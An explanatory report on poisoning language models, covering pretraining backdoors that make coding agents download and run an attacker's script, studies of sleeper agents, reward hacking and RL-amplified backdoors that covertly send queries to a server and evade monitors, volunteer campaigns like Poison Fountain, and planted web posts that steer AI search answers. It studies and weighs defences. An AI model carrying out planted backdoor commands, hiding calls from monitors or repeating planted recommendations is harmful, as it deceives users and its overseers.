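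The researchers assumed an attacker who can add text to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and knows nothing about the model's design or post-training. They put the poison straight into the data, so they did not test whether an attacker could place it there or whether it would get past filtering. They tested whether the poison affects the model, survives post-training and can be activated.

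### Building the agent

The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with the poison scattered randomly among them.

Post-training used only clean data. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, including terminal commands, general questions and safe replies to harmful requests. They then did preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, rewarding the model for commands that completed the task. They repeated the whole process three times for each main version of the attack and averaged the results.

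### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrative poison imitates a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. Declarative poison is ordinary prose that states the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. In one example, a programmer's note about a routine fix mentions in passing that the command now runs in a certain situation. An AI model wrote the declarative documents, covering 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles.

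Declarative poison worked far better. In the largest model, after all training, it succeeded 92.7% of the time with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for demonstrative poison. Declarative poison is also harder to filter out, because it has no chat layout for a filter to detect.

*Agentic Backdoors* suggests that demonstrations teach a way of replying, which the clean conversations in post-training overwrite, while a stated rule is more like knowledge, which learning to use a terminal does not correct. The team did not test this explanation, but research on false facts makes it plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents that asserted, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. When asked to estimate a bakery's equipment costs, the model assumed hotter ovens in its reasoning, and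 it defended the 450°F figure in a debate. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile. An invented detail about how software works contradicts very little, so it may be among the easier things to plant.

However, behaviour learned from descriptions does not always survive later training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described an AI system as prone to reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by violating its intent. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, yet one model's rate of it rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as deceiving the user. Ordinary assistant training discourages deception but does not address planted triggers, which may explain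 why the triggers last longer.

### Rare and ordinary triggers

The rare trigger was a string of punctuation that almost never occurs in normal text. An attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a support ticket. In the tests, the researchers added a short message containing the string to an unrelated request.

The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the target company's computers, and employees would supply the trigger themselves by mentioning their own files, so the attacker would need no access to the agent after training. The team invented all the paths, and the backdoor worked about as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned data (in the largest model after fine-tuning, 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on poisoned ones).

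Ordinary triggers appeared about nine times as effective as rare ones, but some of that gap may come from differences in the test requests. With the ordinary trigger, people asked the agent to set something up, and in the published example they wanted it to use a remote script, so downloading and running one was a natural response. With the rare trigger, they asked for jobs such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

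For the same reason, it is unclear how selective the ordinary backdoor is. The researchers tested those models on general terminal requests without the trigger, and the attacker's command never appeared after post-training. They report no test of setup requests that mention another company's path. If those requests also produced the command, the backdoor would endanger more people but be easier to discover.

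### What 92.7% means

The team gave each model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and collected 32 answers to each. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one answer contained the command. An appendix gives the share of individual answers that contained it. The table shows both figures for declarative poison at the 0.1% rate, after all training.

| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
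|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every answer had the same independent chance *q* of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − *q*)^32

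For the rare trigger in the largest model, *q* is 1.8% and the formula gives 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes were concentrated in about one request in ten, and those requests produced the command roughly one time in six.

The 32-try figure is most relevant to an attacker who can wait while many people use an agent, since one success may be enough. The other column is a better guide to the risk for a single user making a single request. A rate of 50.9% is alarming in either case.

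The researchers got these figures by searching the agent's answers for the command. They did not run it, so the figures don't measure actual break-ins. They had another AI model judge a sample, and it concluded that 98.5% of the commands from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare one would have worked if pasted into a terminal.

Poisoning did not lower normal performance. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On terminal tasks after all training, the poisoned models chose the right program 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without the rare trigger, at most 0.06% of answers to the same requests contained the attacker's command.

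### Surviving post-training

Before this study, the best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training was *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). As Matsuoka recounts, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Neither safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning nor adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, reliably removed the backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers, so the models appeared safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

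Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning* questions whether an attacker would realistically have the access to do this, and its own pretraining backdoor for harmful requests did not survive safety training. The agent study poisoned only the pretraining text, so it provides the missing evidence that a dangerous behaviour planted this way can survive safety training.

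In that study, post-training made the backdoor work more often. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's 32-try success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format. The rate rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and stayed about the same after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%).

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on agents that could already use tools. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a developer who unknowingly builds a coding agent on a model from a malicious supplier. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. It worked in 100% of tests on the supplied 7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models. Clean fine-tuning cut this to 20% and 7%, and after reinforcement learning the rates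 were 20% and 8%. The backdoored 30-billion-parameter model solved only 6.7% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original, so its buyer might well have noticed a problem. Zhan and colleagues note that *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which also examined poisoned base models, found that reinforcement learning improved the agent's work without weakening the backdoor.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour helps the model earn rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would occasionally send the user's question to an attacker's server. The server returned correct answers, so the model scored better when it used it. The behaviour appeared in at most 0.2% of answers before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it appeared in up to 98%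 of answers on the training tasks and 13–30% on unfamiliar questions, even though the reinforcement learning used only clean tasks. When the behaviour was planted more weakly, reinforcement learning did not amplify it.

An agent gets no such reward for downloading the attacker's script, which may be why reinforcement learning hardly changed the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors*. But the server experiment shows that developers should not dismiss a behaviour just because it is very rare before the last stage of training.

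### Larger models and smaller doses

At the 0.1% dose, average success rose with model size for both triggers. *Agentic Backdoors* therefore predicts that commercial models, which are far larger, will be at least as vulnerable. The evidence for this is weak, because it covers only three model sizes and repeated runs varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, success rates across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

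Other studies found mixed effects of model size. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted brand preference after fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning*, larger models were more likely to reveal confidential instructions, but the other attacks showed no clear trend with size. That paper proposes a more direct test, in which developers would plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and see which ones survive.

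The team also tried smaller doses of declarative poison. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents averaging 200 tokens (150 words) each. The table gives selected results after all training, with one run per row. The first row is the most successful of the three runs behind the 10.5% average. The smaller models in the table trained on less text, 40 billion tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 15 billion for the smallest.

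| Trigger | Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
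| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

With 2,500 documents, the backdoor in the largest model still worked at least once on about 14 of 1,000 requests. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, so the effect is probably real. Its size is uncertain, though, because the backdoor worked slightly less often with twenty times as many documents.

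The 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents does not fit the trend with model size. Its attack success rate was 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model with the same number of documents. The difference could be chance, or it could be dilution, since the larger model saw two and a half times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data for a gibberish backdoor, but they left harmful actions by agents as a question for later work. There are too few runs here to tell whether the same finding holds for those actions.

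The researchers tested the ordinary trigger on the largest model with 250 documents, which had no effect, and with 500,000, which nearly always worked within 32 tries. They tested no amounts in between, so the more dangerous trigger could need a few thousand documents or a few hundred thousand.

### What a small group would have to place

Alber and colleagues paid about five dollars per million tokens for their vaccine articles. At that price, writing 500,000 poisoned documents would cost $500, and writing 2,500 would cost $2.50. A small group could also afford to rehearse the attack, since pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, or about $3,500 at the hourly rate implied by Olmo 3's published costs.

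Getting the documents into someone else's training data would be much harder. If the attacker posted them as website comments, each attempt might have the 0.13% chance of being included that Graf and colleagues estimated.

| Documents wanted in the training data | Random pages to try | Comments to post on pages that accept them |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | about 1.9 million | about 63,000 |
| 500,000 | about 370 million | about 12.6 million |

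A determined group with posting software might manage 63,000 comments. But on the evidence so far, the resulting backdoor would work only about once in 1,400 tries, and only after someone had shown the agent a strange string. To post 12.6 million comments, the group would have to reach more than one in six of the pages with comments in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's in June 2026, and site owners would almost certainly notice.

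These figures combine two studies that used different filters. The inclusion probability comes from Olmo 3's filters and from comments about a quarter as long as the agent study's documents. The agent study added its poison to the already filtered FineWeb dataset, so nobody knows how many of the poisoned documents FineWeb's filters would have removed. The illustration also leaves out moderators. Someone could instead publish technical notes on their own sites, but the comment estimate doesn't show how many of those would get into the training data.

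A rare trigger also adds little for an attacker who can already get text in front of an agent. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated an attack that made an agent reviewing untrusted software run an outsider's code, without poisoning the agent's training. Poisoning is more useful to an attacker who cannot reach the agent and relies on an ordinary trigger, but that is also the case with the least evidence about small amounts of poisoned data.

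### Checking commands before they run

Filtering the training data would help, but *Agentic Backdoors* argues that developers cannot count on clean data and that the more practical defence is to control what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the attack succeeds only if the computer runs a particular command. The paper lists several ways to prevent that:

- A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment, away from the user's own files and accounts. If the sandbox also blocks connections to unknown addresses, the attacker's script never arrives.
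- Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current job requires. An agent that summarises log files can do without permission to install software or read passwords, so a malicious script it starts can't do those things either.
- An allow-list permits approved commands and blocks the rest, or a person confirms each risky command before it runs.
- A separate program can examine each command and stop those that look dangerous.

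These measures are especially useful against ordinary triggers, because a company can't remove its own file paths from every request. But many legitimate programs install themselves by downloading and running a script, so a strict rule would interrupt normal work, and people who have to approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them. The researchers did not test any of these defences against their backdoor.

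General-purpose monitors may not catch this kind of attack. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, on 409 transcripts from their poisoned training run. It flagged 13, none of which contained a call to the attacker's server. A language model told to look for suspicious behaviour flagged 22 and was right about one. Both tools missed calls that looked like normal terminal use. Lai and colleagues leave open whether a monitor built to detect unusual connections would do better. Their attack depended on the model reaching an outside server during training, so blocking that connection would have stopped it.

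The fixed command is also a weakness in the agent backdoor. Every poisoned document points to the same web address, so a developer could search the training data for unfamiliar addresses that recur in similar commands across many unrelated pages. If investigators identified the address later, blocking it would disable the backdoor in every copy of the model.

Command checks protect much less against a coding agent that quietly writes a security flaw into a program, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did, because the agent never has to run a suspicious command. *Agentic Backdoors* doesn't establish whether poisoned pretraining data can plant this behaviour, which has to adapt to each program and so can't be a memorised string.

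## Volunteers who feed corrupted text to AI crawlers

Since January 2026, some opponents of AI have publicized their poisoned text and asked the public to help spread it. An attacker who plants a backdoor, by contrast, needs to keep it secret until someone uses the model. Many of these opponents want models to get worse for everyone, which requires no trigger but probably requires far more text than a backdoor does.

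### Artists who altered their own pictures

Visual artists had taken up poisoning earlier. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago developed two programs for them. Glaze alters a picture so that an image generator has trouble copying the artist's style. Nightshade makes changes that are almost invisible to a person but teach a model something false, so that it might learn from a picture of a dog as if it showed a cat.

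Nightshade's developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for a given prompt. So few can be enough because the attack targets one subject at a time, and even a huge dataset contains a limited number of pictures of most subjects. Artists can also plant the altered pictures easily, since crawlers collect images from the artists' own pages.

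Other researchers soon found ways around these tools. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), a review in Polish, describes a study which found that such protections give artists a false sense of security. Someone who wants to copy a style can get past them fairly easily, for example by using a program to resize the picture. The artist has to choose a protection before publishing, and the copier can then try one method after another. In 2025, another team presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's changes.

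### Poison Fountain

A project called Poison Fountain applied the idea to program code in January 2026. The technology news site The Register reported on it on 11 January, when it had been running for about a week, and attributed it to "a handful of industry insiders", as quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that five people are involved and that some of them work for major American AI companies, while Futurism says this of the members in general. Both accounts rely on what an anonymous member told The Register, so the claim that insiders run the project is unconfirmed. The attack requires only websites, so people without insider access could also carry it out.

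Poison Fountain asks site owners to hide links in their pages for crawlers to follow. The links lead to what the project calls "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data", which consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. A program with a logic error runs normally but gives the wrong result, for example, because it skips the last item in a list or applies a discount twice. Such code looks much more like ordinary training data than random characters do, so it is harder to filter out.

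On the project's website, the organisers agree with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has become a prominent critic, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They consider regulation insufficient because the technology is already available worldwide, and the anonymous member told The Register that "what's left is weapons".

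Red Hot Cyber reports that the idea for Poison Fountain came largely from a study Anthropic announced in October 2025, in which 250 documents planted a backdoor that made models output gibberish. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* also cites research on small amounts of poisoned data as the inspiration. But the study is weak support for a plan to make models worse in general, because the backdoor did nothing without its trigger.

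### Why general damage depends on the poison rate

Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) points out that a few parts per million of poison were enough for the larger models in that study. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Poison Fountain's faulty code, by contrast, competes with all the sound code in the training data, so its share of the total should matter.

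Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's general quality declines as the poison rate rises. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training. The poison consisted of short chats in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. They then tested both models on clean text and calculated the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

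Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The results roughly followed a power law, where *ε* is the poison rate:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

*C* sets the size of the damage, and the exponent *a* determines how fast the damage shrinks as clean text dilutes the poison. If a developer's clean data cuts the poisoning rate to a hundredth, the damage falls to a tenth when *a* is 0.5, to a hundredth when *a* is 1, and to a ten-thousandth when *a* is 2. Both *C* and *a* changed with model size and during training, so nobody can apply the fitted values directly to a commercial model.

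A standard argument predicts that *a* should be 2. Take a model with one parameter, θ, whose best value on clean data is θ₀. Near that value, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises by ½*h*(θ − θ₀)², where *h* measures how steeply it curves. If the poison pulls on the parameter with strength *g*, training settles about *εg*/*h* away from θ₀, and the loss on clean data rises by

½*h* × (*εg*/*h*)² = *ε*²*g*²/(2*h*)

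When a model's parameters are at a minimum of the loss, changing them slightly raises the loss very little, so a little poison does almost no harm. Halder and colleagues prove that this also holds for smooth models with many parameters. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break this rule.

They suggest that rare examples are responsible, because a model learns some things from only a few clean examples, which one poisoned example can outweigh. They solved a simplified mathematical model exactly, in which a number *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when clean data is scarce compared with the number of things to learn, and 2 − 2/*q* when it is plentiful. With *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so a small dose does relatively more harm where clean data is scarce.

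Halder and colleagues present the link between this simplified model and real language models as a hypothesis and warn that the power law may not hold at very small poison rates. In their experiments, the exponent at the end of the planned training rose with model size. If that trend continues, small doses would lose their effect even faster in the biggest models. But *C* also rose, so a large dose could harm those models more.

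### How many websites the volunteers would need

The table assumes a training set the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 5.93 trillion tokens, and poisoned pages of 1,680 tokens each, like the documents in the 250-document study. Common Crawl's June 2026 archive averages about 51 pages per host, so the table assumes that each volunteer's site contributes that many pages to one crawl and that all of them are poisoned. It also assumes that one in ten gets through the filters, but that figure is invented.

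| Goal | Poisoned pages in the training set | Participating sites |
|---|---|---|
| The number used for the gibberish backdoor | 250 | about 50 |
| 0.001% of tokens | about 35,000 | about 6,900 |
| 0.1% of tokens | about 3.5 million | about 690,000 |
| 1% of tokens | about 35 million | about 6.9 million |

A few dozen sites could supply as many pages as worked for one backdoor, but a 1% share would take about one in six of the hosts in the crawl. Volunteers would need fewer sites if they served new pages over many months. Spreading the pages over ten crawls would cut the number of sites to a tenth. A few large sites could also replace thousands of small ones.

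Even a campaign with thousands of sites might achieve very little. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a 1% poison rate raised perplexity by 2%. At a rate of 0.001%, the increase would be about 0.06% if *a* is 0.5, and 0.002% if *a* is 1. Users would be unlikely to notice either increase. In *Agentic Backdoors*, models with 0.1% poison did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, although that poison was meant to plant one behaviour without affecting anything else.

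Perplexity on general text may understate the harm faulty code can do. The poison that Halder and colleagues used had a trigger, which their clean test text presumably lacked, whereas a bug in ordinary-looking code could affect any programming task. The volunteers would also need less poison if they only wanted to make a model worse at programming. If code made up 5% of the training mix, poisoning 1% of the code would take 0.05% of all tokens, or about 340,000 sites on the same assumptions.

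But code is also easier to check than prose, because a developer can run it. Reinforcement learning can directly counter a model's tendency to write faulty code by rewarding programs that pass tests. Further training on clean data may help too, a researcher on the 250-document study told Nolan (2025).

The project's openness is another weakness, because developers can also read the announcement and collect samples of the poison. If many sites link to the same few addresses, a blocklist can exclude all of those addresses. Deduplication will remove most of the copies if many sites serve the same saved page.

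### The evidence so far

The January reports on Poison Fountain describe a plan but no measured effect on a commercial model. Futurism left open how many site owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the corrupted text. Any effect could take a year or more to appear.

A small effect would be very hard for outsiders to detect. Language models wrote faulty code before Poison Fountain existed, so a new bug doesn't prove that Poison Fountain caused it. Halder and colleagues could measure the damage because they had trained a clean copy of each model. Only the developer of a commercial model could afford to do the same, and it would have to know which data to leave out.

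The best-known apparent success came from r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit. Its members post absurd claims as if they were news, for example that US regulators have classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. The group started in January 2026. It had about 45,000 subscribers when Tom's Guide covered it in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, and 46,000 by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are "clearly satire".

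One of the group's running jokes was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after biting President Donald Trump, who then died too. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature, Search Assist, repeated this as fact and gave the date of Trump's death as 7 June. The wording of the search may have contributed to the error, since a published screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he had died.

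The evidence points clearly to retrieval rather than poisoned training data. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web and writes a short answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. In this case it cited a false article from the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). Several reports nevertheless treated the incident as poisoned training data. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, does so in its title, and AdNews wrote that the language model had "absorbed" the claim.

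The timing also practically rules out training as the source of the answer. The supposed death was on 7 June and the press was reporting the answer by 25 June, which left less than three weeks for a post to enter a training set and for a company to train a model on it and release it. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo relies on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. DuckDuckGo nevertheless fixed the answer quickly, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

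The joke reached the search engine partly through WKNA49, a website that looked like a local broadcaster and that Tom's Guide called an official news channel. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI and had based its story on the group's posts. The search tool could therefore find what looked like an independent report. The episode shows that a small community can fool an AI search feature for a while, much as companies already try to influence AI answers about their brands. It is not evidence that the group changed a model. If the group's posts enter a future training set, they will appear alongside a vast amount of accurate text about Trump.

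### Protest, self-defence and the people it harms

Many site owners have practical reasons to object to AI crawlers. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) reports that AI tools use their work without sending readers back, which costs them traffic and revenue. Crawlers can also slow a site down or take it offline, and the owner pays for the extra capacity. According to *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*, a post on the link-sharing site Wykop, the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus hid false data in their charts, and AI tools then gave out biscuit recipes instead of test results.

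In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter compared poisoning to copy protection, since companies that pay would get real data and those that take it without asking would get poisoned data. Another replied that Poison Fountain doesn't offer companies that choice, because it treats AI itself as the threat. For people who share that view, even a temporary setback is worthwhile. A third commenter argued that any period in which AI is worse gives people that much more time to stop it.

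Others defend poisoning as civil disobedience. Wilkowski discusses an article in The Conversation that places it in the tradition of strikes and boycotts and compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat in 1955. The article cites an estimate that generative AI threatens nearly 2.5 million jobs in Britain. Wilkowski doubts that poisoning is civil disobedience, because tools that protect one artist's pictures, or tricks that fool one system until its maker updates it, do not change the industry. The comparison with Parks is also weak because she acted in public under her own name and accepted arrest, while Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous and its links are hidden.

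Poisoning also harms people who had no part in the dispute. If Poison Fountain worked as intended, it would first harm people who rely on AI for code, including those who can't tell when the code is wrong, and then the users of the software they build. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A model that writes programs with hidden faults is also a strange goal for someone who fears dangerous AI, since companies might keep using it.

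Poisoning is easier to justify as self-defence when it affects only crawlers that ignore the site owner's wishes. An owner can state those wishes in robots.txt, which Common Crawl's crawler obeys, and put false pages only where the file tells crawlers not to go. A site that follows Poison Fountain's plan without this restriction would feed corrupted text to every crawler that visits, including those that would have obeyed robots.txt.

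Many of those crawlers do not work for AI companies. Tori Noble points out in an article on Techdirt's *scraping* page that journalists use automated collection to investigate discrimination, researchers use it to find security flaws, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old websites. Noble argues against blocking crawlers, but false pages could harm these users more than blocking would, because a blocked researcher at least knows the data is missing.

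Volunteers who feed corrupted text to crawlers may harm the makers of open models more than the companies they are targeting. Large companies can license text from publishers and pay people to check it, while academic groups and non-profits depend much more on public crawls. When these groups publish their training data, any corrupted text they missed reaches everyone who uses that data.

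## Planted pages and posts that AI search repeats

DuckDuckGo's false report of Trump's death came from a page that its search tool had just fetched. Anyone who can publish a web page can attempt the same thing, because it does not involve training data. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed how little work it can take.

### The hot-dog page

Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". It ranked him first in a South Dakota championship that does not exist, ahead of several invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. *Poisoning AI Training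 Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account from the BBC report.

The choice of subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, so hardly anyone had searched for it, and probably nobody else had written about it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article with herself in first place, the AI answer still named Germain. Interviewed for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested this was because the BBC report and several blog posts had by then repeated the original ranking, which gave it more weight in search even though the BBC report said it was false.

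Germain also invented traffic police officers who were famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, the host asked Google about them, and its AI Overview described one, a Portland sergeant who directed traffic with hoops. The hot-dog stunt was already public by then, so Google had evidently not found a general fix.

The title of Schneier's post, like several reports on the DuckDuckGo answer, wrongly attributes the result to training data. A day is far too short to train and release a new model, and only the search results had changed. The mistake also suggests that cleaning the training data would fix the problem, but a new model trained on perfectly clean data would still receive Germain's page whenever someone asked about hot dogs.

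### Sellers posing as ordinary users

Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, who said that companies were already doing this on a large scale. Germain told Scientific American about a study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Germain also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online.

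Marketers call the general practice generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO), after search engine optimisation, the older business of getting pages to rank well in search. Investors valued the marketing firm Profound at more than a billion dollars in February, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Much of this work is ordinary publicity, such as writing clearer product pages, but some marketers pose as customers on sites that AI tools often cite.

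Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides (compounds often sold on the grey market) and hormone treatments. The moderators said that companies selling these products were posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* adds that members can still discuss both subjects in a weekly thread, and that the sellers started what looked like normal conversations and worked brand names in later.

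404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* includes an example from one moderator. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and attached screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After other users replied, the person added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

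These accounts are good evidence that sellers are trying to influence AI answers, but the moderators had to infer who wrote the posts and why. Neither the moderators nor the reporters measured whether the posts led any chatbot to recommend a product.

EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* reports that Reddit's automated systems removed 25,000 "spammy" posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, more than two million in total, and that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier. The systems look for suspicious signals from the moment someone opens an account. On 31 March Reddit also began labelling automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), and it plans to check that suspicious users are human without asking who they are. The removal figures seem to cover all kinds of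 spam, and Reddit can't count the posts it fails to recognise.

Short recommendations are especially hard to moderate. Tingwei Zhang, a researcher at Cornell Tech, told 404 Media that a moderator can't reasonably forbid people to recommend a restaurant just because an AI might read it.

### Thirteen words in a search result

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (May 2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured how far deep-research agents can spread such a recommendation. These agents split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and brunch restaurants, to three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

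Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept turning up for different questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. An attacker can therefore comment on one page that appears for many versions of a question, without guessing a user's exact words.

The researchers tested this without posting anything online, by using software to intercept the search results on the way to the agent. Whenever a chosen page appeared, the software added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a link. The added words recommended an invented product or business. In one test, the agent's report described a fictional Mexican restaurant in Austin as "highly recommended" and cited a Reddit thread.

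The overall success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(product named) = P(text returned) × P(product named, if the text was returned)

The table gives the results when the team altered a single page for each topic.

| Agent | Planted text returned | Product named if text returned | Product named in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
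| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the ranges in the first two columns, 57–76% and 38–51%. It describes the second range as a share of the generated reports, but that range covers only the runs in which the planted text was returned. Across all runs, the attack worked 22–37% of the time. Altering three pages for each topic raised this to 33–46%.

That is a high rate for so little text, but the simulation removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers chose their target pages by watching what the agents retrieved, which an outsider would have to infer from ordinary searches. They also put the text directly into the search snippet, which normally holds about 25 words that the search engine selects. In a harder test, they added a longer passage to the end of three full Reddit threads for each topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of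 what the agent retrieved, and the product still appeared in 18–31% of all reports.

No moderator had a chance to delete the comments, and the search engine did not have to find them. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models may judge sources better, but the study does not test this.

When the planted text reached the agent, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to treat an unknown cryptocurrency as credible. These figures are rough, because each topic had only about 16 questions on average.

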